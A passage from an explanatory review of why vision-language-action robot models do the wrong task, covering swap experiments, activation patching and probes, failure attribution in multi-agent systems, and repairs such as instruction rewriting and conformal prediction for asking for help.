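Some evidence suggests that many of these robots start on the right task. In *Grounded Semantic Re-Binding for Robust Instruction Generalization in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Yin and Zhang (2026) compared the movements a model predicts after a paraphrased instruction with those it predicts after each of the ten standard instructions. For π0.5, the closest match was the right task in 94% of cases, although the robot completes only about 74% of tasks when the instructions are paraphrased.

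In an earlier study, *From Intention to Execution*, Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried to separate intention from execution more directly. They built 50 simulated tasks, mostly of the form "put A on B", and counted a robot's intention as correct if its gripper came close to object A at any moment. On average, a fine-tuned version of π0 had the correct intention in 84.5% of episodes, grasped the right object in 54.4% and completed the task in 30.4%. They conclude that these models usually have the correct intention but often fail to carry it out.

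Their measure would count the kitchen robot's intention as correct, since it goes straight to the cup before taking it to the wrong place. It also counts a gripper that passes near the right object on its way to another one. The original versions of these scenes contain only the two objects in the instruction, so the gripper has little else to approach. When Fang and colleagues added distracting objects and wrote instructions that required common sense, π0's rate of correct intentions fell to 38.9%. In the other 61.1% of episodes, the gripper never came close to the right object, but these figures don't show whether it picked up a different one.

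### Succeeding without a meaningful instruction

*LIBERO-PRO* reports that some robots complete the intended task even when the instruction is random letters. With the salad dressing removed from the scene, the arm still went to where the bottle usually stood and closed its gripper on nothing. With a can of alphabet soup in the bottle's place, the robot picked up the soup. These are qualitative examples rather than counts, but they suggest that the robot had memorised a trajectory for that scene.

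*Stable Language Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) replaced every LIBERO instruction with a generic command such as "do something". π0.5 still completed 46.9% of the original tasks, and π0 completed 26.3%. On the Goal suite, where the scene doesn't indicate which task to do, they completed only 10.8% and 2.2%.

"Do something" doesn't specify a task, so the robot can't have misread it as asking for a different one. The robot wasn't obeying the instruction either, because it chose its task based on the scene. But the benchmark still checks for the original task, so it records *intended task done*. Success rates can therefore overstate how often robots follow instructions, as well as hiding what they do when they fail.

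Li and colleagues tested how much of a robot's success depends on the instruction by giving it the instruction for a different LIBERO task and checking whether it completed the original one anyway. OpenVLA-OFT did so 96% of the time on the Object suite and 74% of the time on Spatial, but never on Goal. On every suite, at least 97% of the original OpenVLA's success depended on the instruction. Whether a VLA ignores its instruction therefore depends on both the model and the suite.

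The 0% on Goal is probably a good result, because OpenVLA-OFT most likely did what the substitute sentences said, although Li and colleagues didn't check. Each substitute was the standard instruction for another task in the same scene, and OpenVLA-OFT normally completes about 98% of those tasks when given those instructions.

Their results also help explain the puzzling stability in LIBERO-Plus, since rewording an instruction doesn't affect a robot that never uses it. Paraphrases lowered a robot's success rate only where it needed the instruction. For OpenVLA-OFT, the only clear drop was 10.4 points on the Goal suite.

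### Swapping the instruction in a familiar scene

A better experiment gives the robot a new but feasible instruction in a familiar scene, then checks whether it does the new task or the old one. Fei and colleagues did part of this in 2025 when they changed "pick up the alphabet soup" to "pick up the tomato sauce", and success fell almost to zero. In recordings, the robots still tended to go for the soup, but the main results count only successes at the new task.

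Two studies from 2026 counted how often robots competently did the wrong task. *When Vision Overrides Language* introduces LIBERO-CF, a set of 50 new tasks in LIBERO scenes. *Encoded but Not in Control*, by Jiang, Cao and colleagues, changed only the name of the object to pick up, in ten simulated scenes and six real ones. It tested two vision-language-action models (VLAs) and two world-action models, which also learn to predict how the scene will change.

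| Experiment | Model | Requested task done | Familiar task done | Neither done | Familiar task as a share of failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *When Vision Overrides Language* | OpenVLA-OFT | 0.4% | 78.6% | 21.0% | 79% |
| | π0 | 9.6% | 45.0% | 45.4% | 50% |
| | π0.5 | 13.2% | 60.9% | 25.9% | 70% |
| Jiang and colleagues, simulated | π0.5 | 11.5% | 69.5% | 19.0% | 79% |
| | GR00T N1.7 | 0.5% | 90.9% | 8.6% | 91% |
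| | FastWAM | 0.0% | 95.0% | 5.0% | 95% |
| | LingBot-VA | 1.3% | 84.4% | 14.3% | 86% |
| Jiang and colleagues, real | π0.5 | 5.8% | 74.2% | 20.0% | 79% |
| | GR00T N1.7 | 3.3% | 90.8% | 5.9% | 94% |

The last two columns are calculated from the published rates and assume that no episode completed both tasks. That assumption may not be exactly right. In one group of LIBERO-CF tasks, π0 touched the requested object in 70.9% of trials and the familiar object in 37.1%, so it must have touched both in some trials. The "neither" column could also include episodes where the robot completed a third task, because each study checked for only one alternative.

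In these tests, the robots competently did the wrong task in at least half of all failures, and for most models the share was around 80% or higher. The robots also seem to have had much of the skill they needed. In Jiang and colleagues' simulated scenes, the requested objects were visible and within reach, and each had appeared in the training data. In one group of LIBERO-CF tasks, removing the familiar object raised average success at the requested task from 20% to 40%. This is some evidence that the robots meet Shah and colleagues' capability condition, although neither study tested whether a little tuning would fix the problem. The evidence is weaker for the LIBERO-CF tasks with objects that the robots had never encountered in fine-tuning.

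Similar behaviour had appeared in simpler agents a few years earlier. Dorn, Alex and Krueger (2023), in *Goal Misgeneralization as Implicit Goal Conditioning*, found that agents given explicit goals still took some of their goals from features of the environment. A VLA similarly seems to take part of its goal from a familiar tabletop, in addition to its instruction.

These rates don't measure how often a robot would do the wrong task in someone's kitchen, because the researchers chose scenes that the robots strongly associated with one task and then asked for a different one. Results from the Goal suite suggest that a robot trained on many tasks in the same kitchen would default to one task less often. In *InstructMove*'s (2026) tests on 100 fixed scenes, even π0.5 could sometimes redirect its arm to a different object when the description changed. But it also frequently grasped something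 when the instruction was empty or named an object that wasn't there.

### How many failures are misreadings?

None of these studies measures how many failures are like the kitchen robot's, which came from how its encoder processed the sentence. In the swap experiments, the robots mostly did whatever task they associated with the scene. Both kinds of failure look the same to an observer, who sees the robot complete a different task from the one requested. But π0.5 mainly reached for the familiar object even when it received no instruction, so the sentence may have had little to do with the choice in many of these episodes. Jiang and colleagues could also usually recover the requested object from the models' internal activity.

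A closer match would be a robot that does neither the requested task nor the scene's usual one. Chen and colleagues saw π0.5 do this in some trials, but they had sometimes changed the scene rather than the instruction. They also reported the result as a share of all trials, not of failures. *RoboFollow* (2026) describes a real robot that tried to pick up a blue cube when the instruction asked for a red one. This looks like a misreading, but it is a single episode, and the robot could also have misjudged the colours or had a habit of picking up the blue cube.

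Newer benchmarks should make the three outcomes easier to count. *Beyond Linear Decodability* (2026) introduces RoboTwin-IF, which keeps the opening scene fixed, changes only the goal, and has a separate success check for each goal. Researchers could run all of a scene's checks on each episode in that scene.

The Goal suite would allow a more specific test for misreadings. Suppose a robot turns on the stove when told to "turn on the stove", but puts the bowl on the plate when told to "turn on the range". The scene is the same both times, so if this happened repeatedly, the change in wording would have to be responsible rather than a habit tied to the scene. The robot would have competently done a task that nobody requested. Kim and colleagues have already run about 143,000 episodes of this kind. If they saved how each one ended, they could check whether the robot completed one of the other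 nine tasks when it failed the requested one. Until someone checks, their results are compatible with misreadings causing anywhere from none to nearly all of the failures.

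## Can experiments show which part misread the instruction?

Researchers can see from how an episode ends that a robot did the wrong task, but they have to intervene inside the robot to find out whether its encoder returned the wrong code or its controller mishandled the right one. In the clearest cases, intervening identifies the faulty part. If the encoder returns the same code for "sink" as for "bin", no controller could tell the two requests apart. If the controller sends the robot to the bin even when it receives the correct code for "sink", a better encoder wouldn't help. But in the robot failure that researchers have examined most closely, changing either part improves the behaviour, so a successful repair doesn't identify the part at fault.

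### Three methods

The most direct method is to substitute a correct goal code. Suppose the kitchen robot puts the cup in the bin when someone says "sink" but in the sink when someone says "basin". An engineer records the code that the encoder returns for the "basin" sentence, then sets up the kitchen exactly as before. The engineer gives the "sink" sentence again but sends the controller the recorded code in place of the encoder's output. If the cup now goes into the sink, the controller could do the task and lacked only the right code. If the cup still goes into the bin, correcting the encoder would not have been enough. The engineer should also try the code for an unrelated task, because any disturbance might keep the arm away from the bin.

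Most VLAs have no layer labeled as encoding the goal, so researchers have to search for a place where a substitution works. In *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) replaced π0.5's instruction with meaningless filler of the same length, and the robot completed the chosen task in only 12 of 150 episodes. They then averaged the network's activations (the numbers its layers compute) over a few runs with the real instruction and substituted those averages for the filler's activations. The robot completed the task in 137 of 150 episodes, compared with 139 under the real instruction. Substituting activations from a different task produced only 2 successes.

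The substitution worked in early layers of the vision-language half of the network, so that half can supply a goal that the rest of the network carries out. This result is weaker evidence about misreadings, because the filler didn't name a competing task. When a VLA misreads "sink" as "bin", information about the bin may also reach the arm by routes that the substitution doesn't change.

The second method *decodes the task with a probe*, a small classifier that predicts the task from a network's activations. An engineer runs the robot on many instructions, records the activations at one layer, trains the probe on some of the recordings and tests it on the rest. Its accuracy can be compared with guessing, which would be right 10% of the time for ten equally common tasks. If the probe predicts "sink" while the arm moves toward the bin, information about the sink reached at least that layer.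 If it predicts "bin", the error had probably occurred by that layer.

A probe can find information that the controller never uses. If each task has its own scene, a probe can also identify the task from the camera image alone, so its success doesn't show that the network processed the instruction. A negative result isn't conclusive either, because a simple probe can miss information that the network stores in a complicated form.

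The remaining method *replaces internal features during a run*, which researchers call activation patching. They run the network on a normal instruction and save its activations at every layer. Then they give it an altered instruction with the same camera image. Finally they repeat the altered run, but swap in the saved activations at one layer and let the later layers compute an action from the mixture. If d is the distance between two actions, the effect of the patch is

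recovery = 1 − d(patched, normal) / d(altered, normal)

If the altered instruction moves the action 10 units away from the normal one, and the patch brings it back to within 2 units of normal, the recovery is 80%. Substituting a goal code is the special case where the patch replaces everything the encoder passes to the controller.

### Why reworded instructions fail

Yin and Zhang used patching and related tests to find out why VLAs fail when someone rewords an instruction. They studied three models on LIBERO's Goal suite and trained them with one standard sentence per task. They ran most of their tests on VLA-Adapter because it comes closest to having a separate encoder and controller. Its language half is Qwen, a pretrained vision-language model that robot training leaves almost unchanged. Its action half is a separate network of 24 blocks.

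Yin and Zhang first checked whether the models still distinguished the tasks after the instructions were reworded. π0.5's predicted movement was closest to its movement for the right task about 94% of the time, compared with 67.5% for VLA-Adapter, 51.6% for SmolVLA and 10% by chance. Yin and Zhang conclude that the models keep the correct task internally but fail when they turn it into action.

That conclusion fits π0.5 better than VLA-Adapter or SmolVLA. About a third of VLA-Adapter's predictions and nearly half of SmolVLA's were closest to a wrong task, and these are the most likely misreadings in the study. A prediction can also be closest to the right task without being accurate enough to complete it. SmolVLA completed only 4.47% of the tasks in LIBERO-Para, the benchmark of reworded instructions, even though its movements resembled the right task more than half the time.

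In the patching experiment, researchers ran VLA-Adapter with a standard instruction and with a reworded one under identical conditions. During the reworded run, they replaced only the Qwen output that enters the last block of the action half with the corresponding output from the standard run. This removed 96.8% of the difference between the two runs' predicted actions and raised success from 60% to 96%. The patch did more than steady the arm, because inserting Qwen's output for a different task shifted the predicted action towards that task.

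Yin and Zhang take this as proof that Qwen's output still contains the right information and the action half mishandles it. But the action half succeeded 96% of the time when it received its usual input from Qwen, so one could equally say that it failed because Qwen's output had changed.

Qwen processes the instruction together with the current camera image, but VLA-Adapter also has a main visual pathway that doesn't depend on Qwen's image input. When Yin and Zhang gave Qwen a fixed dummy image and left the main pathway unchanged, success on reworded instructions rose from 46.82% to 61.58%. A fixed natural image raised success by about 7 points. The changing camera image had apparently been making Qwen's output less consistent across wordings.

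They also looked for a consistent effect of wording. Using eight tasks, they identified 32 directions in which Qwen's output tends to move when an instruction is reworded. They then removed those directions from its output on the two remaining tasks. The gap between the actions for standard and reworded instructions fell from 0.436 to 0.228, while removing 32 random directions left it almost unchanged at 0.439. In 20 test episodes, the success rate rose from 55% to 90%. Because removing the directions helped on tasks not used to find them, they probably reflect the instruction's phrasing rather than the task it requests.

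### Adding a better encoder

If Qwen's output is too sensitive to wording, an obvious repair is to add a steadier encoder. Yin and Zhang chose T5, a language model that receives the sentence but no image, and froze it. Adding it to VLA-Adapter barely helped. They found out why by giving the two encoders conflicting instructions:

| Instruction given to Qwen | Instruction given to T5 | Success on reworded instructions |
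|---|---|---|
| Correct | T5 not installed | 46.82% |
| Correct | Correct | 47.31% |
| For a different task | Correct | 5.11% |
| Correct | For a different task | 44.0% |
| Always "perform the task" | Correct | 70.94% |

The three middle rows come from the same trained robot, which followed Qwen and almost ignored T5, probably because Qwen's output was sufficient for the standard sentences used in training and the action half would have gained little by also depending on T5. For the last row, Yin and Zhang trained the action half while giving Qwen the same uninformative sentence every time, so only T5 provided information about the task.

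This improvement came from training the action half to work with a different encoder. Training that half from scratch doesn't explain the gain, because VLA-Adapter's standard recipe does that too. Since the gain comes from the new pairing, the comparison can't show how much each part contributed.

The same approach raised SmolVLA's success rate from 4.47% to 49.12% after Yin and Zhang moved the point where T5's output enters the network. For π0.5, they kept the original instruction pathway, which already handled new wordings well, and the success rate rose only from 73.60% to 75.59%.

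A small test on a real robot showed a different kind of failure. Six tasks used the same arrangement of objects, so only the instruction could distinguish them. The standard VLA-Adapter made the same motion whatever the instruction was, rather than confusing one task with another, and failed all 60 trials. The version with T5 succeeded in 15 of 30 trials with standard instructions and 12 of 30 with reworded ones.

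### When changing either part works

Two different repairs can fix the same failure. Suppose, for example, that the goal code is a single number. In training, the encoder returned 1 for the standard "sink" sentence and 0 for the standard "bin" sentence, and the controller learned to go to the sink whenever the code is above 0.5. A reworded request for the sink then produces 0.4, so the controller puts the cup in the bin.

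The fault is a mismatch between the encoder and the controller. An engineer could repair the robot either by adjusting the encoder so that this wording produces 0.6 or by lowering the controller's threshold to 0.3. Neither change affects the standard sentences. The training data give no reason to prefer one repair over the other, because any threshold between 0 and 1 would have fitted the demonstrations perfectly.

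VLA-Adapter seems to have a fault of this kind. When the instruction is reworded, Qwen's output often still contains the task but shifts in a direction that affects the action half. Removing the 32 wording directions between the two halves corrects much of this. An engineer could build this correction in as the last step of the encoder or the first step of the controller.

The fault is clear only at the extremes. If the reworded "sink" request produced a code of exactly 0, it would be indistinguishable from a request for the bin, and no threshold could separate the two. If it produced exactly 1 and the arm still went to the bin, the encoder would not be at fault. For anything in between, assigning the fault requires a specification of what the encoder must deliver. If the specification required every wording of a request to produce a code within 0.1 of the standard one, the error would be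 in the encoder. If it instead required the controller to accept any code above 0.3 as a request for the sink, the error would be in the controller. VLA-Adapter has no such specification, because training fits the action half to whatever Qwen returns for the standard sentences.

A patch can work in one place even if the fault is elsewhere, because patches work best where a correct signal has the most influence. In VLA-Adapter, that place is the last block of the action half, where replacing Qwen's output recovered almost the whole action. But when Yin and Zhang trained that block alone, the robot succeeded in only 34 of 100 test episodes with reworded instructions. Training the last four blocks raised this to 49%, and training the whole action half with T5 raised it to 75%.

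In the other two models, even the influence is spread across layers. The best single-layer patch recovered 31.3% of the action difference in π0.5 and 10.5% in SmolVLA. The question of which layer misread the instruction may have no useful answer for these models.

Swapping encoders within one design gives somewhat better evidence about the encoder. Yin and Zhang built a small model called ParaVLA that processes language and images separately until its final action network. With T5 as its encoder, it succeeded on 92% of standard instructions and 91% of reworded ones. With the same controller design but the language part of SmolVLM as the encoder, the figures were 85% and 41%. The controller could still be responsible for the failures, though, because Yin and Zhang trained these models only on standard sentences. A controller trained on varied wordings might have worked well with either encoder.

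### Information that the robot doesn't act on

Probes can find information in a network that its behaviour doesn't reflect. Grant and colleagues tested five VLAs with several categories of prompt, including the correct instruction, an empty one and a version beginning with "do not". They report that a probe on the late layers of each model could identify the category with over 99% accuracy. Yet π0.5 did the task in 29 of 30 episodes when told not to, compared with 26 of 30 when given the normal instruction.

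Grant and colleagues conclude that VLAs encode the prompt but use it only when the scene leaves the goal unclear. The negation result fits that account, but it doesn't show whether the robot misread the negation or represented it correctly and failed to use it. A probe can detect a "do not" prompt from those words alone, even if the network doesn't represent what they forbid. A better test would be to train a probe on some sentences to distinguish forbidden tasks from requested ones, then check whether it works on prohibitions with different wording.

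They also patched the action half directly, recording its activations during one task and inserting them while the robot faced a different scene with a different instruction. π0.5 followed the recorded task's path in 99.6% of 1,968 episodes. Random activations of the same size did not make it favor that path. On a real arm, the inserted activations made the robot switch tasks in all 26 trials in one direction and 18 of 26 in the other, compared with none of the 49 trials without insertion.

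The activations stood for something narrower than a task. When the researchers moved the recorded task's object by 10 to 15 centimetres, the arm still went to the old position in all 50 trials, closing on empty air or picking up whatever was there. An engineer who substitutes a "correct" code in the kitchen could similarly mistake what the code stands for. If the cup and sink are always in the same places, it may stand only for a route between two points rather than for "cup in the sink".

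Grant and colleagues use experiments like these to derive rules for locating a fault. If the robot goes confidently to the wrong place, the action half is probably at fault, and if it makes no committed movement, the vision-language half probably is. The kitchen robot goes confidently to the bin, so the first rule points to its controller, but the mistake was in its encoder. The rule probably works better for damaged codes than for valid codes that stand for the wrong task. When Yin and Zhang inserted Qwen's output for a different task, the predicted action moved towards that task, so a wrong signal from the vision-language half can also send the arm somewhere definite.

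A robot acting on a partly wrong signal can look clumsy. In another test, Grant and colleagues blended the activations of two tasks in π0.5's action half. When a quarter of the signal came from the other task, only 4 of 35 episodes resembled that task, but successes at the requested task fell from 34 to 19. With an equal blend, 34 of 35 episodes resembled the other task. So when a robot completes no recognisable task, the cause could sometimes be a mixture of two goals rather than poor motor control.

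Wulff and Cangelosi (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, examined which kinds of words affect the action half. They tested π0.5 and GR00T N1.7 on 10,000 moments from recorded LIBERO demonstrations. They altered the instructions by substituting synonyms or more general words, reversing directions such as "left" and "right", naming objects that weren't in the scene, or deleting the text. Reversing directions had a strong effect on both models, while naming an absent object had a fairly small effect, even though it made the task impossible.

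The study measures how much each change affects the model's error in reproducing the original demonstration. As Wulff and Cangelosi point out, this shows that language influences the action, but not that the model interprets the language correctly. If "left" becomes "right", a robot that understands the change should depart from the demonstration, but a confused robot might too. They also patched only the action half, so their results can't show whether an error began in the language half.

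Their most useful finding for diagnosis may be that a popular shortcut, *attribution patching*, can be unreliable. True patching needs another run of the network for every layer and position. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once by multiplying the difference between the two sets of activations by a gradient, which measures how strongly a tiny change at each point would affect the result. In GR00T N1.7, the estimates tracked the true effects closely, with a correlation of 0.946. In π0.5, the correlation was only 0.089, and for reversed directions the estimates for several layers had the wrong sign. An engineer who relied on the shortcut could blame the wrong layers.

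### Agents made of several language models

Some language-model agents consist of several models with separate roles. In Magentic-One, for example, an orchestrator assigns work to other agents that browse the web or handle files. If the orchestrator misunderstands a request and the web agent competently carries out the resulting subtask, the failure has the same structure as the kitchen robot's. These agents communicate in plain language, so an engineer can read the equivalent of the goal code.

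Even so, people and models find it hard to say which part caused a failure. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), a different team from the robot researchers Yin and Zhang, proposed a counterfactual definition in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* The pair (i, t) is a *decisive error* if replacing agent i's action at step t with a correct one turns a failed run into a success. The earlier steps stay the same, and the later ones are adjusted so that they are correct too. If several pairs qualify, the definition picks the earliest.

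Suppose a user asks for a flight to Sydney in Nova Scotia. The orchestrator writes only "Sydney", and the web agent, which can also see the original request, finds a flight to Australia. The run would have succeeded if the orchestrator had written the full name or if the web agent had checked the request. Under the definition, the orchestrator is at fault because it acted earlier. A robot's encoder always acts before its controller, so by the same rule the encoder would be at fault whenever correcting either part alone would work. The rule gives researchers a single answer to score, but the experiment itself provides no reason to choose the earlier part.

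Zhang and colleagues collected 184 failures from 127 systems in a dataset called Who&When. Three experts spent about 84 hours finding the errors in the logs and were uncertain about 15 to 30% of their own annotations. The researchers then had language models look for the same errors. The best method for identifying the responsible agent was right 53.5% of the time, and the best method for identifying the step was right 14.2% of the time. Random guessing would average about 21% and 12%, so the models did much better than chance on the agent but only slightly better on the step.

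Those figures come from GPT-4o, which is far weaker than current models. The results were also more useful in aggregate than case by case. Across all of Magentic-One's failures, each of the three methods correctly identified the web agent as the component most often at fault, which might be all an engineer needs to know when deciding which component to improve.

Part of the difficulty may come from expecting each failure to have a single explanation. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that a failure can have several valid explanations, depending on one's perspective. Language models scored nearly at random on Who&When, but they did well on this paper's benchmark, which allowed for several explanations and sampled each model's answer several times.

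Newer work reruns the agent with a different action instead of asking someone to imagine the result. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, tested 13 models on 62 failures by agents doing simulated back-office work for an online shop. Each model read a failed run, then chose one step to change and a replacement action. The researchers restored the shop's records to their state before that step, carried out the replacement and let the original agent continue five times. They subtracted the success rate of a placebo, in which the agent repeated its original action before continuing, from the success rate with the replacement. Without the placebo, a model would get credit for runs that succeeded only because the agent had another try.

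The highest-scoring model, Grok 4.7, raised the success rate by 51.3 points, though the differences between models weren't statistically reliable. Five of the 62 failures were not repaired by any model. This test differs slightly from Zhang and colleagues' definition because the same fallible agent has to finish the job after the correction. Canale and Soulis also note that a repair can work without being made at the earliest cause. For example, an agent might misread a request and go on to refund the wrong customer, but replacing an action just before the refund could still prevent it.

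*Causal Agent Replay* (2026) addresses cases where several steps interact. It resamples a step, measures how the outcomes shift, and divides the credit using Shapley values, a method from game theory that averages each contributor's effect over every order in which the contributors could join. The division is fair, but it can hide whether a misread instruction required one correction or two. If correcting either the encoder or the controller would be enough, the part corrected first gets the credit, and averaging over both orders gives each part half. If both corrections are needed, the part corrected second gets the credit, and each part again receives half. Reporting the outcome of each correction separately, and of both together, would distinguish the two situations.

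Rerunning a failure also requires restoring everything that affected it. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that someone labeling a failure from a finished transcript can't tell its cause from something that merely accompanied it. But they also found that a rerun can mislead. They saved 24 states of a simulated task and restored five copies of each. The copies of each state always matched one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when the simulated tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when the tools failed 20% of the time. The saved files had left out the current position in a sequence of random numbers, and restoring it removed every difference.

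Robot experiments can have the same problem. π0.5 generates each movement from random noise. Grant and colleagues found that inserting activations reproduced a recorded action exactly only when they also reused the original noise. They reused it on the real arm but not in most of their simulated runs.

Researchers can test an attribution method by planting an error and checking whether the method finds it. Pakhomov and Nijkamp describe Who&When Pro, a successor to Who&When that contains 12,326 labelled failures, made by replaying runs and injecting a single error into each. Researchers could do the same with a robot by passing its controller the bin code in some episodes and tampering with the controller in others, so that they would know which part caused each failure. A method that couldn't distinguish these cases would deserve little trust on natural failures, where the mismatch may be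 subtler, with neither part clearly wrong.

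## Which repairs does each description recommend?

Engineers have to choose a repair even when no experiment has settled which part was at fault. They would fix the part that misread the instruction under module-level attribution, or change the training or supervision of the whole robot under system-level attribution. Under either description, making the robot more skilful without improving how it reads instructions is a tempting repair that can do harm.

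### When more competence does harm

In *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, Ngo, Chan and Mindermann give this danger as a reason for separating capability failures from goal misgeneralization. In their example, better predictions can make the planning agent with biased scoring more effective at the wrong thing. They also describe a game in which an agent learned to collect keys for opening boxes. Keys were scarce in training but outnumbered boxes in the test, where the agent kept collecting keys it had no use for, so making it collect faster would not have helped.

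The argument is conceptual, and whether it applies to a particular robot depends on how often the robot misreads instructions and how bad the results are. The 100 instructions from the earlier example can show when it applies. Each intended outcome scores +1, each neat delivery to the wrong place −5 and each fumble 0.

| Encoder accuracy | Controller success | Intended outcomes | Wrong outcomes | Fumbles | Score |
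|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 90% | 72 | 18 | 10 | −18 |
| 80% | 100% | 80 | 20 | 0 | −20 |
| 95% | 90% | 85.5 | 4.5 | 10 | +63 |
| 95% | 100% | 95 | 5 | 0 | +70 |

Giving the original robot a perfect controller slightly lowers its score. Ten fumbles become eight intended outcomes and two wrong ones, and the two wrong ones lose more points than the eight gain. Keeping the old controller and raising the encoder's accuracy to 95% adds 81 points.

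Write p for the encoder's accuracy, c for the controller's success rate and h for the harm of a wrong outcome. The score for 100 instructions is

100 × c × [p − h(1 − p)]

Increasing the controller's competence, c, lowers the score whenever the bracket is negative, which happens when the harm, h, is greater than p/(1 − p), where p is the accuracy. At 80% accuracy, this threshold is 0.8/0.2 = 4, so a harm of 5 is just above it. At 95% accuracy, the threshold is 19. Improving the encoder raises the score at any level of harm, as long as the controller sometimes succeeds.

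The threshold depends on treating fumbles as harmless. If the robot loses 1 point for dropping a cup, the threshold at 80% accuracy rises from 4 to 9, because a better controller prevents some of that damage. The formula also assumes that the controller is equally skilled at right and wrong tasks. At a harm of 5, both robots in the first two rows score less than a switched-off robot, which scores 0.

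Either label can therefore mislead an engineer. Someone who calls the misreadings a capability failure might respond with general training that mostly improves the arm. Someone who calls them goal misgeneralization might conclude that more capability is dangerous, although reading instructions is a capability and improving it is the best repair in the table.

### Repairing the reading

One way to improve how a robot reads its instructions is to reword them without changing the robot. Watts and Cui did this in October 2026, after measuring how much a single edit to an instruction can affect success. In one simulated scene, π0.5 turned on the stove 100% of the time when the instruction was "switch on the stove" and 2% of the time when it was "switch on the hot plate". Replacing "plate" with "dish" lowered success by 56 points for π0.5 and 19 points for its predecessor π0. Writing "pepsi" instead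 of "Pepsi" raised success by 44 points.

The usual remedy is to train on many wordings of each task. The version of π0 in this study had already been trained this way, which Watts and Cui estimate improved its success on naturally worded requests by 20% in relative terms. Single edits still changed its success rate by up to 61 points.

They then searched for the best wording of each task. A language model proposed 16 wordings, the researchers scored each one in simulation, and the model used the scores to propose the next batch, for three rounds. With ordinary instructions, π0 did 21 points worse on tasks involving objects missing from its training vocabulary. With the best wordings, the gap was 3 points. Much of π0's apparent inability to do new tasks was therefore difficulty with the wording.

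A search like this needs many trials of each task, which nobody can run in advance for every request, so Watts and Cui looked for rules that would carry over to new tasks. They collected scored wordings from eight simulated tasks. For other tasks, they scored wordings by comparing the robot's predicted gripper movements with human demonstrations. A language model condensed this evidence into 10 to 20 rules, such as keeping "plate" rather than "dish" and changing "onto" to "on". Another model uses these rules to rewrite each new instruction once before the robot moves. The robot's parameters don't change.

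On 12 tasks that were not used to develop the rules, success rose by about 4 to 7 percentage points from starting rates of 23 to 26%, a relative gain of 16 to 27%. The requests included 363 that people wrote in their own words after watching a video of the task, and some that a model had made deliberately convoluted. Rewriting the requests without the rules accounted for part of the gain. On the human-written requests, success was 6 to 11% higher when the rewriter used the rules than when it didn't. For π0.5, the method raised success on tasks in its training set from 93.6% to 97.8% and made no difference on other tasks.

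These results come entirely from simulation, and they measure only how often the agent succeeded, so the study doesn't show which kind of failure the extra successes replaced. Under the weights used above, five extra successes in 100 are worth 5 points if they replace fumbles and 30 if they replace deliveries to the wrong place.

Adding a rewriter also adds a component that can misread the instruction. Changing "hot plate" to "stove" helps in a kitchen that has only a stove, but in a kitchen with both it would cause the kind of error it was meant to prevent. Watts and Cui found that some edits have no consistent effect even for one robot. Adding "purple" to "eggplant" raised π0's success by 61 points on one task and lowered it by 30 on another, so no fixed rule about colour words could work for both tasks.

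Rewriting the instruction is attractive partly because it doesn't require knowing which part of the robot is at fault. The rewritten sentence avoids the problem whether the encoder handles "hot plate" badly or the controller handles the resulting code badly.

### Asking when the reading is uncertain

When the sentence doesn't contain enough information, or the robot has no good way to choose between two readings, rewriting can't help, but the robot can ask. Suppose the robot with 80% accuracy asks about 30 of its 100 instructions, including 16 of the 20 it would have misread, and every answer makes the right reading clear. It now has the right code 96 times, and its score rises from −18 to 68.4 before any deduction for the questions. Asking improves the score as long as each question deducts less than about 2.9 points, nearly the value of three completed tasks.

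The difficulty is in choosing those 30. Language models can report how confident they are in each reading, but a reported confidence of 90% doesn't mean that the model is right 90% of the time. Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, dealt with this by using *conformal prediction*, a statistical method that turns unreliable confidence scores into a guarantee. Their system, KnowNo, works as follows:

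1. A language model lists up to four possible next steps for the robot, and the system adds the option "not listed here".
2. The model gives each option a confidence between 0 and 1.
3. The system keeps every option whose confidence is above a threshold.
4. If one option remains, the robot carries it out. If several remain, it asks a person to choose.

The threshold comes from a calibration set, which is a set of situations where people have marked the right answer. For each one, the system computes 1 minus the model's confidence in the right answer, so a high number means the model did badly. With 19 situations and a target of 85%, the method sorts the numbers and picks the 17th smallest, because 85% of (19 + 1) is 17. If that number is 0.7, the threshold is a confidence of 0.3. A robot with confidences of 0.55 for the sink, 0.35 for the bin and 0.10 for the shelf would then ask "sink or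 bin?"

If a new situation comes from the same source as the 19 old ones, its number is equally likely to fall at any of the 20 possible ranks. So the probability that it is among the 17 smallest is at least 17/20, and whenever it is, the system keeps the right answer among its options. This guarantee doesn't require the model's confidences to be accurate. Ren and colleagues found that a weaker model, GPT-3.5, still met its 85% target for choosing the right plan, but it had to ask for help in 86% of cases, compared with 67% for a better model.

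In a test of the method, a robot arm sorted toy food according to a person's preferences, only some of which the language model had received. With a target success rate of 75%, the arm succeeded in 74% of trials, compared with 38% without help. It asked for help at least once in 92% of the trials where it could, so a person had to be available nearly all the time.

The guarantee holds only if new requests resemble the calibration set, the person answers correctly, and the robot can carry out the chosen step. It also covers only the average rate of success, which matters for a robot that misreads confidently. Suppose the kitchen robot's encoder assigns full confidence to the wrong reading in 20% of cases. With a target of 75%, the robot can satisfy the guarantee without asking anything, because it already reads 80% of requests correctly, yet at a harm of 5 its score stays negative. Conformal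 prediction can make up for poor uncertainty estimates, but only by having the robot ask more questions. With a target of 85%, the threshold falls so low that the robot asks about nearly everything.

Better models should need to ask fewer questions. *CoFineLLM* (2025) fine-tunes a language model to leave fewer options above the threshold, and the robot needed help less often as a result. Recent models still don't ask enough by default. *CLARA* (2026) reports that vision-language models are overconfident when interpreting vague commands. Adding clarifying questions brought the results closer to what users wanted, though the system has so far produced images of the outcome rather than robot movements.

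In *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*, Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy (2026) removed the assumption that the robot can carry out whatever it decides to do. Their robot draws ten candidate movements from its policy. A learned model of the world predicts the outcome of each, and a vision-language model describes these outcomes in words. A verifier model compares the descriptions with the person's instruction, with "none of the above" as an extra option. Conformal prediction then narrows the options. If a single movement remains, the robot carries it out. If several options remain, it asks what the person meant. If only "none of the above" remains, it asks a person to take over and correct the movement, and later trains on the correction.

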